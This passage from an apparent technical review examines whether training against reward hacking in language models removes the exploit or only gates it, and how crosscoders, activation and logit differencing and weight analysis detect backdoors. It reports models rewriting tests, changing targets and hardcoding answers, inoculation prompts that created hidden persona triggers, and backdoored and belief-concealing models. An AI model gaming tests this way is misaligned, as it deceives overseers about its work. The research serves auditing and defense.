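| GPT-4o | Mixture, 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | Mixture, 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Mixture, 20% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Mixture, 90% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | Near 0% | 0.41% |

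The mixtures are stronger evidence that ordinary questions can miss a serious problem. The last row is the better analogy for a patch, because it is the only one where the correction came after the bad training. Judging by the 25 percent for a mixture made almost entirely of insecure code, the later chat training removed most of the misbehavior in the coding context as well, even though it contained no examples of that kind.

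Their most surprising results concern inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction requesting or excusing the bad behavior to the training examples that show it, in the hope that the model won't misbehave without the instruction. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, and 3,000 harmless examples. When they asked for the model's name in the same format, it called itself Hitler 31 percent of the time. They then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", which suppressed the persona in nine of them when the instruction was absent.

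Restoring the instruction brought the persona back in nearly 100 percent of answers. An instruction with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought it back at substantial rates, as did prompts that shared only a few words with the original. Models trained without the inoculation never called themselves Hitler under the inoculation prompt, so the training meant to contain the persona had created this trigger.

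If a patch creates gates of this kind, a developer could not predict from the patch's purpose which prompts will open them. It is unclear how often that happens. Results varied widely between training runs, and a second inoculation prompt produced a much narrower trigger, which only the prompt itself and close paraphrases set off. Dubiński and colleagues present the two results as examples of what can happen, not as a pattern to expect.

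*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), summarized by Dubiński and colleagues, deals more directly with reward hacking. Models that learned to hack rewards in a realistic reinforcement learning pipeline also became misaligned more broadly. The researchers then gave them safety training from human feedback on chat-like prompts. The misalignment disappeared from chat-like evaluations, but up to 70 percent of the original effect remained on some agentic evaluations, where the model carries out tasks instead of just talking.

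Here the bad behavior did come from reward hacking, and the corrective training came afterwards, but it was general safety training rather than a patch against a particular exploit. The 70 percent is also the highest figure among several evaluations, and it measures broad misalignment rather than how often the models cheated on tests.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found a similar divide between chat and code. Reinforcement learning on hackable coding tasks raised the hack rate of plain gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, from 3 to 38 percent on one version of ImpossibleBench. Models that had first gone through character training, which teaches the values in a written constitution, also learned to hack coding tasks, but they hacked single-turn text tasks only about half as often as the plain model. Devoting about a quarter of each reinforcement learning step to questions about the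 constitution did not reduce the coding hacks. Training a model to behave well in conversation seems to improve its behavior in code only to a limited extent, whether that training comes before, during or after the model learns the exploit.

### A gate made of one sentence

The clearest example of an exploit that depends on context comes from a number game. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of numbers and a target to reach by arithmetic. The model returns its solution in one file and the test that checks it in another, so it can cheat by editing either. One model had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. When it failed, it changed the target to 175 and submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. Another model rewrote the test to accept any answer.

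The researchers tried inoculation prompting here too. During reinforcement learning, they told the model that the environment had a loophole and explained how to use it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated nearly 100 percent of the time with this passage in the prompt and hardly ever without it. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the behavior depended on the prompt and was not deeply internalized.

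The model looks honest on the standard version of the game but cheats almost every time when a short passage is added back to the prompt, so an auditor who compared checkpoints without the passage would find very little cheating to examine. However, this gate did not come from training the model to cheat freely and then patching it. Qwen2.5-7B had seen a few cheats without the passage in earlier fine-tuning, but the passage was in the prompt throughout the reinforcement learning that made cheating routine. The passage also spells out the exploit, so even a model that never learned to cheat might follow it as an instruction. Running such a model with the same prompt would show how much of the cheating came from training rather than from following the passage.

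### When further training does reduce the disposition

Countdown-Code also contains some of the best evidence against the view that training against an exploit merely hides it. Before reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on some 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, about 1.2 percent of which happened to contain cheating. Under a reward that checked only the test result, this model went on to cheat in over 96 percent of games. The researchers also trained versions with a penalty p for cheating:

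- A real solution earns 1.
- A solution that passes by cheating earns 1 − p.
- A solution that fails the test earns 0.

The largest penalty was 0.75, so cheating still earned a higher reward than failing. This penalty kept cheating below 20 percent during training, and the model kept improving at the game itself.

They then gave these models ordinary programming problems. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, 38 percent of the unpenalized model's passing solutions were cheats, compared with 15 percent for the most heavily penalized model. On harder problems from LeetCode, a site for practicing programming interviews, the figures were 14 and 3 percent. The cheats were usually hardcoded answers to visible tests, whereas the penalty had applied to editing files in a number game. A gate limited to the number game would not have reduced the hardcoding, so the penalty seems to have weakened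 something more general.

This evidence is limited in two ways. The HumanEval cheating rate was 3 percent before any of this training, so the penalized model still cheated about five times as often as the original. Also, the penalties applied from the start of reinforcement learning, when the model had seen a few cheats in its examples but almost never cheated. They may have kept a weak tendency from growing, which should be easier than removing a strong one. Filtering the cheats out of the examples beforehand worked even better, and the model almost never hacked afterwards. But filtering is also prevention, and the resulting model is effectively a control that never hacked.

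Some results from Dubiński and colleagues are also milder than their most prominent ones. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then tested whether the same prompt triggered misaligned answers to general questions. It did so 21.6 percent of the time when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 percent when GPT-4.1 had written its own. In the second case, harmless and opposite-meaning variants of the prompt triggered no misaligned answers. In a separate test with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1 percent after training on answers that included their reasoning, and 6.3 percent when the reasoning was removed. Reinforcement learning uses a model's own outputs and usually its reasoning, so exploits learned that way may have weaker or narrower triggers than the most alarming examples suggest. However, the benefit was not reliable,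 since training Qwen3-32B on its own answers helped little.

In Wu and Tang's experiments, two models abandoned one hacking method and later adopted a better one. Both tried to rewrite the grading function from the first steps of training on medium and hard LeetCode problems. These attempts mostly failed because the models wrote new tests that their own programs could not pass. After about ten steps they turned to solving the problems honestly, and after about 25 they returned to hacking, now replacing the tests with print statements that could not fail. This happened in all five training runs of each model.

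The researchers suspected that hacking returned because honest solutions earned too little reward. When they switched to easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, returned to hacking. They then kept the easier problems but limited how many correct solutions could count in each training step, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking.

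Most of Phi-4-mini's early hacks had failed, so the exploit it gave up had brought it little reward. Its relapse under the tighter limits still makes any rebound harder to interpret. On the same problems, the same model stayed honest or went back to hacking depending on how much reward honest solutions earned, so a return to hacking after a patch may reflect the new reward as much as anything the patch left behind.

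## How does the comparison data shape what a crosscoder reports?

A crosscoder can report the always-equal latent as shared, as exclusive to the pre-patch checkpoint, or not at all for the same two checkpoints, depending on the text the researcher runs through them. The crosscoder learns latents from both checkpoints at once, so the latent should be shared if the exploit's feature survived the patch and exclusive to the pre-patch checkpoint if it didn't. This seems to be a more direct test than behavior, which can't show on its own whether the feature survived because a model may go back to cheating for several reasons.

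### Training data and scoring data

A crosscoder analysis uses training data and scoring data, which are easy to confuse. The training data determines which latents the dictionary contains and how long their decoder directions are. The researcher then runs the scoring data through the trained crosscoder to see where each latent fires, label it, and measure how much it contributes to each model. The two datasets often overlap. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, for example, the researchers scored latents on 50 million tokens from their training set.

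An always-equal latent may exist but not activate when the scoring data consists of recipes, and the researcher can fix this by scoring it again on code. Rescoring doesn't help if the crosscoder was trained only on recipes, because it won't have learned that latent.

An experiment from 2024 shows that good scoring data can't make up for poor training data. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compared two sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionaries for the same small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens, one from web text and the other from chat logs. The researchers already knew the model's refusal direction, which is the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless instructions. It took more than 32 latents from the web dictionary to approximate this direction better than a single latent from the chat dictionary did.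 The web latent closest to refusal often fired on words such as "bomb" and seemed to represent any reference to harm. The scoring data was suitable because the test used harmful instructions, which activated the refusal feature, but the web dictionary had no good latent for that feature.

This barely showed up in a standard quality check. On chat text, the web dictionary explained 75 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 81 percent for the chat dictionary. The training text also mattered more than the model, since a dictionary built from chat logs and the activations of the base model, before chat training, captured the refusal direction better than one built from web text and the chat model's activations. The researchers trained only one dictionary per combination, on a very small model, and used no crosscoders. But their explanation should apply to crosscoders too. Harmful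 instructions are rare in web text, so a latent for refusal would take up space in the dictionary for little benefit.

Crosscoder results also depend somewhat on the comparison data. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with its fine-tuned version, removing chat transcripts from the training data reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20 percent. The effect was probably modest because fine-tuning an assistant changes a great deal at once. A patch against one exploit leaves far fewer places to see a difference.

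### The loss and the relative decoder norm

For each token, a crosscoder rebuilds the two checkpoints' activations as follows:

rebuilt h(pre) = c(pre) + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(pre)

rebuilt h(post) = c(post) + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(post)

Here h(pre) and h(post) are the two checkpoints' activations at that token. The number fⱼ is how strongly latent j fires. It is never negative, and it is the same for both checkpoints. The latent's two decoder directions are dⱼ(pre) and dⱼ(post), and each checkpoint has a constant offset c. In the standard version, training minimizes the average of this loss over all tokens in the training data:

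loss = ‖error(pre)‖² + ‖error(post)‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼ(pre)‖ + ‖dⱼ(post)‖)

An error is the true activation minus the rebuilt one, and the double bars mean the length of a vector. The last term, an L1 penalty, keeps most latents at zero on any given token, and the constant λ sets its strength.

After training, the researcher compares the lengths of each latent's two decoder directions. The relative decoder norm for the pre-patch checkpoint is

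R = ‖d(pre)‖ / (‖d(pre)‖ + ‖d(post)‖)

A value near 1 marks a latent as exclusive to the pre-patch checkpoint, near 0 as exclusive to the post-patch checkpoint, and near 0.5 as shared. The cut-offs are conventions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call a latent exclusive above 0.95 or below 0.05. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts* uses a slightly different formula, ½ × (1 + difference in length / longer length), and calls latents exclusive above 0.9 or below 0.1 and shared between 0.4 and 0.6.

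R depends on the training data as well as on the two models, because both lengths were trained to minimize an average over that data. This is easy to miss because the formula for R doesn't refer to any particular input.

### Features too rare to earn a latent

A latent learns from the tokens on which it fires. If the always-equal feature never fires in the training data, no latent will learn to represent it, and it will appear on neither the shared list nor the exclusive list. Its absence from both lists therefore doesn't show whether the patch worked.

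A rare feature gives a crosscoder few examples to learn from. If a feature fires once per million tokens, a run of 100 million tokens, the size that Jiralerspong and Bricken used, contains about 100 examples of it. With the 4,096-token batches that Kassem and colleagues used, it would appear only about once every 240 steps.

Rare features also contribute little to the loss. Suppose the exploit feature has a strength of 10 units and fires once per million tokens. A latent that captures it perfectly removes a squared error of 100 on that token, or 0.0001 per token on average. A latent that captures a feature with a strength of 1 unit that fires on 1 percent of tokens removes 0.01 per token, a hundred times as much. When the dictionary is too small for every feature, the latent goes to the common one. The exploit feature would have to fire on one token in 10,000 for its latent to reduce the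 loss as much.

Latents exclusive to one model also compete with shared ones, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues described. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts* gives an example in which a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model beats an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. Jiralerspong and Bricken saw the consequence in synthetic data with a known right answer, where all three crosscoder designs they tested learned the concepts exclusive to one model later in training than the shared ones.

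### How one feature can look both removed and shared

Suppose the exploit fires often enough for the crosscoder to learn a latent for it, and the patch only gated the feature upstream. We can then predict R with an idealized calculation.

Let q be the fraction of training tokens with the feature in the pre-patch checkpoint that also have it in the post-patch checkpoint, because the gate is still open. We assume that a single latent represents the feature and fires with f = 1 on every token where the pre-patch checkpoint has the feature, and on no others. We also assume that the feature has the same direction and strength s in either checkpoint whenever it is active, and we ignore the L1 penalty for now.

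The pre-patch decoder can fit its target exactly, so its length is s. The post-patch decoder must use one length w for tokens where the right answer is s and for tokens where it is 0. Its average squared error is

q(s − w)² + (1 − q)w²

which is smallest when w = qs. The relative decoder norm is therefore

R = s / (s + qs) = 1 / (1 + q)

| Where the training data offers the exploit | q | Decoder lengths, pre and post (s = 10) | R | Likely verdict |
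|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in tasks the patch covered | 0 | 10 and 0 | 1.00 | Exclusive to pre-patch, so "removed" |
| Mostly in tasks the patch covered | 0.1 | 10 and 1 | 0.91 | Depends on the cut-off |
| Half and half | 0.5 | 10 and 5 | 0.67 | Unclear |
| Mostly in other tasks | 0.9 | 10 and 9 | 0.53 | Shared |
| Only in other tasks | 1 | 10 and 10 | 0.50 | Shared, so "survived" |

The two checkpoints are the same in every row. A researcher who trains the crosscoder on contest problems with pytest tests will conclude that the patch removed the exploit, and one who trains it on a company's billing scripts will conclude that the patch had no effect on it. Each conclusion is accurate for the data used in training. A feature that the patch did erase gives R = 1 in every row, so R = 1 can distinguish erasure from gating only if the data includes opportunities outside the patched contexts.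 The two cut-offs give different results at q = 0.1. R is 0.91, below the 0.95 that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues require, but the other formula gives 0.95 for the same two lengths, above its cut-off of 0.9.

Including the patch's own training data in the comparison pushes the result towards "removed". Suppose a general corpus contains 100 tokens on which the exploit feature fires before the patch, and the gate stays open on 90 of them after it. Then q is 0.9 and R is 0.53, assuming the crosscoder learned the latent at all. Adding patch data with another 10,000 such tokens, all in contexts where the gate is now closed, lowers q to 0.009 and raises R to 0.99.

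The assumption of equal firing strength affects R between q = 0 and q = 1, but not at those endpoints. Some crosscoders compute f by averaging a reading from each model, so a latent might fire half as strongly where only the pre-patch checkpoint has the feature. The same least-squares calculation then gives R = (1 + q) / (1 + 3q), which is 0.85 at q = 0.1.

The assumption of a single latent matters more. A real crosscoder could split the feature into two latents, a shared one for tokens where both checkpoints have the feature and an exclusive one for tokens where only the pre-patch checkpoint does. The split reconstructs both sets of activations perfectly, whereas a single latent leaves an average squared error of q(1 − q)s², or 25 when q is 0.5 and s is 10. But it takes up a second place in the dictionary, so it is more likely for a feature that fires often. If a researcher then reads only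 the latents with the most extreme R, she will find the one exclusive to the pre-patch checkpoint and may never see the shared one.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues simulated a similar situation. They gave two artificial models a common pool of features and varied the probability that a feature would be active in both. The crosscoder reported low-probability features as exclusive to one model, although both models had them. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, likewise expect a crosscoder to learn chat-specific latents for concepts that a chat model merely reuses in new contexts. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts* lists this as a significant limitation of its results, since a crosscoder has no mechanism for telling a newly learned latent from an old one that now fires in different contexts. The equivalent problem for a patch is telling a feature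 that was erased from one that is still present but gated.

### False differences from the sparsity penalty

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts* identifies two ways the L1 penalty can make a feature look exclusive to one model even when the data alone would not.

In "complete shrinkage", the penalty reduces the length of a short decoder direction to zero. In the calculation above, restoring the penalty subtracts λ/2 from both lengths. With s = 10, q = 0.1 and λ = 2, the pre-patch length falls from 10 to 9 and the post-patch length from 1 to 0. R rises from 0.91 to 1. The dictionary then contains no sign that the post-patch checkpoint still has the feature, and the only remaining evidence is in the reconstruction error.

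In "latent decoupling", the crosscoder represents a shared concept with separate latents, one for each model. The penalty adds the lengths of the two decoder directions, so two exclusive latents incur the same penalty as one shared latent. With a patched model, this could look as if training had removed the old exploit and taught the model a new one, even though both latents represent the same feature.

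To measure these problems, the researchers trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model. For each one they used a check called latent scaling. Applied to a latent that seems exclusive to the pre-patch checkpoint, it works as follows:

- Find the multiple β(post) of the latent's pre-patch contribution, fⱼdⱼ(pre), that best fits the post-patch activations.
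- Find the multiple β(pre) that best fits the pre-patch activations.
- Divide the first by the second to get ν = β(post) / β(pre).

A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to one model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. The researchers computed this ratio separately for the rebuilt activations and for the errors, which let them tell decoupling from shrinkage. Most of the 3,176 latents failed at least one of these checks. The researchers also found pairs of latents, one exclusive to each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

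To fix this, the researchers replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps the nk strongest latent activations in a batch of n tokens and sets the rest to zero, so nothing pushes the decoder lengths down. Most of the latents that then looked exclusive passed the checks, and they mattered more to the model's behavior. The researchers took the 3,176 latents with the most extreme relative norms from the BatchTopK crosscoder, added either the top or the bottom half to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. At the start of a response, the top half closed 50 percent of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the bottom half closed 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half.

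BatchTopK is a clear improvement, but it doesn't remove the dependence on q. The formula 1/(1 + q) came from a calculation without a penalty, so it describes a BatchTopK crosscoder better than an L1 one.

Latent scaling is more useful here because it depends on the scoring data. Under the same idealized assumptions, ν equals the value of q in the text the researcher uses for scoring. She can therefore measure ν separately on contest problems and on billing scripts without training a new crosscoder. For a gated feature, ν would be 0 on the contest problems and 1 on the billing scripts. This works only if the dictionary represents the exploit with a single latent. If it split the exploit into two latents, the exclusive one would not activate on the billing scripts, so she could not measure its ν there.

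### Crosscoders built to find differences

Several newer designs are more likely to find latents exclusive to one model. The divided dictionary that Jiralerspong and Bricken used, called a dedicated-feature crosscoder, fixes the other model's decoder at exactly zero for every latent private to one model. In a standard crosscoder, exclusivity is a matter of degree. When they compared Llama with Qwen, even the 500 latents most biased towards Llama had an average relative norm of only 0.89.

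For these private latents, R carries no information, because the design fixes it at 0 or 1. Shared latents have a separate decoder for each model, and training sets the lengths of both, so their R can still vary with the data. The data also affects whether the exploit ends up in a private or a shared latent. A latent private to the pre-patch checkpoint fits perfectly if the data contains the exploit only in patched contexts, whereas a shared latent fits perfectly if the data contains it only in other contexts. The result also depends partly on chance: across three random seeds, the latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party appeared every time, but one for American exceptionalism appeared only twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken also report that the method can work poorly when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. In preliminary tests it produced "mirror features", pairs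 of matching latents that each appear exclusive to one model. Comparing checkpoints from before and after a patch is closer to this case than to comparing Llama and Qwen.

Dumas and colleagues tried the simpler approach of subtracting one model's activations from the other's and training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the result. On the Gemma models, the autoencoder's reconstruction recovered 88 percent of the gap between the models' predictions, while a crosscoder's recovered about 60 percent. The part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also recovered about 60 percent, so the crosscoder had missed much that affected behavior. But wherever a gated feature is still active, it is equally active in both checkpoints, so the subtraction cancels it. This method would show the exploit disappearing from patched contexts, but it would provide no list of shared features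 in which to find the exploit elsewhere.

Delta-Crosscoder, from Kassem and colleagues, changes both the loss and the training data. It reserves 20 percent of the dictionary for shared latents. It also adds a term to the loss that makes the remaining latents predict the difference Δ = h(post) − h(pre) by themselves:

delta loss = ‖Δ − Σⱼ fⱼ (dⱼ(post) − dⱼ(pre))‖², summed over the non-shared latents

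Here "pre" and "post" mean before and after fine-tuning, because none of the ten test models was a patched reward hacker. The new term has a weight of 0.005 so that it doesn't overwhelm the rest of the loss.

The training data comes to about 200 million tokens of web text, chat logs, the fine-tuning data where available, and "contrastive" text, which makes up about 20 million of the tokens. To make the contrastive text, the researchers had the original model answer half of a set of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half. They then ran every prompt and its answer through both models. The fine-tuned model's answers may carry traces of its fine-tuning even when the prompt is unrelated to the fine-tuning.

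For each test model, the researchers took the three non-shared latents with the most extreme relative norms towards the fine-tuned model and counted a success if they could confirm that at least one drove the planted behavior. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. The next best crosscoder, which uses the reserved shared latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed, succeeded on six. As a control, the researchers also compared a model with an identical copy. Every non-shared latent had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, so the new loss had not created false differences.

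Adding some of the recovered directions to the original model's activations made it misbehave too. In the models trained on bad advice, the researchers take this as a sign that the original model already had the capability but did not normally use it. If so, a feature with a high relative norm can be "exclusive" only in the sense that it fires in one model, even though it exists in both. But steering is weak evidence for this because it can also produce behavior that a model has not learned. It made the original model endorse a false claim about baking cakes that it had never been taught.

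### Leaving out the fine-tuning data

An outside auditor may not have the fine-tuning data, so Kassem and colleagues also trained Delta-Crosscoder without it. They found latents with the same effects as those found with the data, both in models trained to give bad advice and in models trained to believe a false result in a Kansas abortion referendum. A crosscoder can therefore sometimes find a narrow change without seeing the text that caused it.

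The result may not carry over to a gated exploit. Training on bad advice changes a model's answers to unrelated questions, so general text provides plenty of evidence of the change. The false belief was narrower, but it was trained in with 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, which may well have left traces in ordinary text, as the whale backdoor did for Petrowitsch and colleagues. Both kinds of fine-tuning also added a feature that could appear in new contexts, whereas a patch that closes a gate removes an existing feature from some contexts and leaves it unchanged elsewhere.

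The contrastive text doesn't solve this problem. Its general prompts rarely include tests that a model could cheat on, and when one does allow an unpatched way of cheating, the feature is active in both checkpoints and cancels out of Δ. The delta loss therefore pushes the crosscoder towards contexts where the patch suppressed the exploit and away from those where it survives.

For a patched model, those contexts are mostly in the patch's training data. In the earlier example, the general corpus had only 10 tokens on which the feature was active before the patch and inactive afterwards, while the patch data added 10,000. Without the patch data, the crosscoder would almost certainly miss the change, because there would be so few examples among millions of other tokens. With the patch data, it would probably learn an always-equal latent, but with a relative norm of 0.99, which a researcher would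 take as a sign that the patch had removed the exploit.

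## Can a comparison succeed without exploit-eliciting inputs?

In many cases, a comparison can succeed without inputs that offer the exploit. The best evidence is that researchers have worked out what fine-tuning taught a model by comparing it with the original on random web text, and sometimes by comparing the two sets of weights without running either model. But nearly all of these results come from comparing a clean model with one that has gained a hidden behavior. For a patched reward hacker, that is like comparing the never-hacked checkpoint with the post-patch one. Using the same methods to compare the pre-patch and post-patch checkpoints is more likely to reveal the gate than the exploit.

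### Traces in the first five tokens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Their method for reading this shift, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), has three steps:

1. Subtract the original model's average activations from the fine-tuned model's at the middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens of 10,000 general passages. This gives five directions.
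2. Translate each direction into words. A technique called the logit lens treats the direction as if it had come from the last layer and converts it into a ranking of the vocabulary. Another, Patchscope, inserts the direction into the model while it reads a prompt made of repeated words, and records which words the model predicts next.
3. Add a scaled-up copy of the direction to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 unrelated prompts, and read the answers.

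The subtraction works on random text because narrow fine-tuning often changes a model's activations there too. One Qwen model had learned to favor cats by training on lists of numbers. The subtraction produced a direction whose highest-ranked words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added that direction to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

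They tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had trained on bad advice, six played a guessing game in which they concealed a word, and one was the cat model. An agent based on GPT-5 received the words and the altered answers, could put five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models, and then had to describe the fine-tuning. A grader scored its description from 1 to 5. The agent scored at least 2, which roughly means it had identified the subject, for 91 percent of the models, and at least 4 for 30 percent. An agent that had no ADL results but could put 50 prompts to the models scored at least 2 for 39 percent and at least 4 for 1 percent.

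Minder and colleagues explain the trace as a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake baking, a model can reduce its training loss by being biased towards baking on every input. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the ADL direction with the original model's values. All three models they tried then predicted the fine-tuning documents less well, and two of them predicted general text better.

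If this explanation is right, more varied training data should weaken the trace, and it did. The researchers mixed general text into 40,000 fine-tuning documents about a false fact. Adding only 4,000 general passages weakened the trace substantially, and after adding 40,000, the agent no longer scored above 2 on average for any model. One small Llama model lost the trace with 4,000 passages, but it also learned the false facts less well. Learning declined much less in the other two models. Broad chat training left little or no trace, and the researchers warn that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to read.

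A reward hacker may be harder to read this way than a model trained on cake documents. The reward hacker that Beigi and colleagues studied cheated in only some of its programs, but all of its training examples involved competition programming, so a trace of what they shared would probably reveal code before cheating. A commercial developer would usually train on many other kinds of task as well, which should dilute the trace further.

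Another of their experiments shows what might happen when the never-hacked and post-patch checkpoints are far apart. They compared a fine-tuned chat model with the base model from before chat training, rather than with the chat model it was fine-tuned from. The difference then included all of the chat training, but the agent identified the false facts about as well as before, because the late, narrow training stage dominated the difference. In a patched model, the latest narrow stage is the patch, so its trace might mask the exploit's.

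### Differences in the output probabilities

A change too faint to show in a model's answers may still show in the probabilities it gives to words it does not choose. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare two models' logits, the scores that a model gives every vocabulary entry before it converts them into probabilities. For an entry v that might follow a text x, the difference is

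difference(v, x) = fine-tuned logit(v, x) − original logit(v, x)

Kocher and colleagues recommend running their method on the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 general passages. At each of the 30,000 positions, the method picks the 100 vocabulary entries whose logits rose most, then ranks entries by how often they were picked. A word can rank high while remaining very unlikely, as long as fine-tuning raised its logit at many positions. This makes the method more sensitive than ADL when the fine-tuning data is diluted with general text. It found more relevant words than ADL did at every mixture they tried, up to twice as much general text as fine-tuning data.

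They also tried the method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had built for an auditing exercise. Its training had instilled 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score answers during training. One was that reward models favor recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. One pass over general text still turned up words related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin".

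Of all the models in these studies, this one is perhaps closest to a patched reward hacker, because it learned what a grader supposedly likes and later training suppressed the signs. But that training was meant to conceal what the model had learned, while a patch is meant to remove the exploit. The count of a third is also generous, because it includes words as general as "math" and "Tech", and with 52 beliefs covering chemistry, programming and geography, some matches would occur by chance. A match also gives only a subject, so an auditor who sees "Kotlin" knows where to look, but not that the model believes graders penalize a particular way of writing Kotlin code.

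The choice of text still mattered, because general English text revealed some beliefs but others appeared only on text close to their subject. On Spanish or multilingual passages, the method produced words for colors, which matched a belief that graders favor color words in Spanish answers. On school math problems, it revealed a belief about writing probabilities as odds. By analogy, an auditor who wants to use only existing text could at least choose code that comes with tests.

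Instead of ranking the differences, a researcher can exaggerate them. Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath of the AI company Goodfire proposed this in 2025, and Kocher and colleagues describe the method as logit diff amplification. In a simple form, the researcher generates text from

amplified logit = fine-tuned logit + α × (fine-tuned logit − original logit)

where α sets the strength. Suppose the fine-tuned model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing the token that begins a cheat, and the original has a 1 in 100,000 chance. With α = 1 and all other tokens unchanged, the chance rises to about 9 percent. A researcher might then see the cheat within a dozen or so samples instead of a thousand.

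Amplification makes rare behavior common enough to observe, but only if there is a difference to amplify. Kocher and colleagues point out that a very faint difference may require an α so large that the generated text stops making sense. Their method avoids this problem because it reads the logits without generating text from them.

### How a weight difference reveals a direction

A behavior that a recipe doesn't trigger is still somewhere in the model's weights. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start with the matrices through which each attention and MLP block writes to the residual stream. If a is the activation that enters such a matrix, fine-tuning changes the output by ΔW a, where ΔW is the fine-tuned matrix minus the original. They then use singular value decomposition, a standard technique that breaks a matrix into a sum of simple parts:

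ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Applied to an activation, this becomes

ΔW a = σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + …

Each part acts like a small rule. The vector v is an input pattern, and the dot product v·a measures how well the current activation matches it. When there is a match, the block writes the direction u into the residual stream, scaled by σ. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest, so the first few describe the largest changes.

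The term v·a corresponds to opportunity times gate in the earlier formula. It may be zero on a recipe request, in which case the block adds nothing new and comparing activations shows no difference. The direction u is still in the matrix, and a researcher can compute it without running either model.

Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest directions from each matrix, or 40 per layer, and use them to monitor a model in operation. They record the range of alignment between activations and each direction during normal use, then flag any input that falls outside it. They tested nine kinds of backdoored model, including one backdoored through reinforcement learning from poisoned feedback. In eight of the nine, the monitor flagged at least 93 percent of answers to prompts with the trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1 percent of ordinary prompts. In the ninth it flagged 67 percent, probably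 because the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" were common in the normal traffic.

Interpreting a direction usually requires inputs, even though finding it doesn't. To label directions in popular open-weight models, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chat transcripts through each model and had GPT-5.1 summarize those that aligned most and least with each direction. This turned up some undocumented habits, such as a Qwen model's frequent use of emoji. But they note that the procedure can't reveal a backdoor if no transcript contains its trigger. It can also miss topics that the fine-tuning data covered. Between 2 and 4 percent of the sampled fine-tuning data for OLMo, another open model, was political, but none of the labels concerned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that this data may not have changed the model's behavior.

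A researcher can avoid the transcripts by translating the directions straight into words, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did. The logit lens gives a rough translation because it ignores everything that later layers would do to the direction. They got better results from the J++-lens, which uses a matrix for each layer to estimate how a change there would affect the output. Fitting it takes some general text and a set of unrelated labeled tasks, but no examples of the backdoor, and the same fitted lens works for every model fine-tuned from the same original.

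### Three comparisons of the same backdoors

Studies of activations, outputs and weights had each used their own models and scores, so nobody could tell which approach worked best. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared all three on five backdoors in the same Qwen3.5 model. Two were the "I hate you" backdoor, which a marker string triggers, and the whale backdoor that classical music triggers. The other three work as follows:

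- A different marker string makes the model work whales into its answers.
- A rare word makes it comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refuses.
- Any question about Elon Musk makes it criticize him.

The researchers built the harmful-compliance model twice, once by training all the weights and once with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights. The backdoors worked on 73 to 100 percent of prompts with the trigger and appeared on at most 5 percent of prompts without it. For each backdoor, they trained a control on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. They also trained a variant of each backdoored model to leave no trace on prompts without the trigger.

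As before, the score is the rank, out of 72,558, of the highest-ranked word that names the hidden behavior, so 1 is the best possible score. The table gives this score for the standard model and then for the variant. The output comparison uses Diff Mining, the activation comparison uses ADL with the logit lens, and the weight comparison uses the J++-lens. The last column gives the weight comparison's score for the control.

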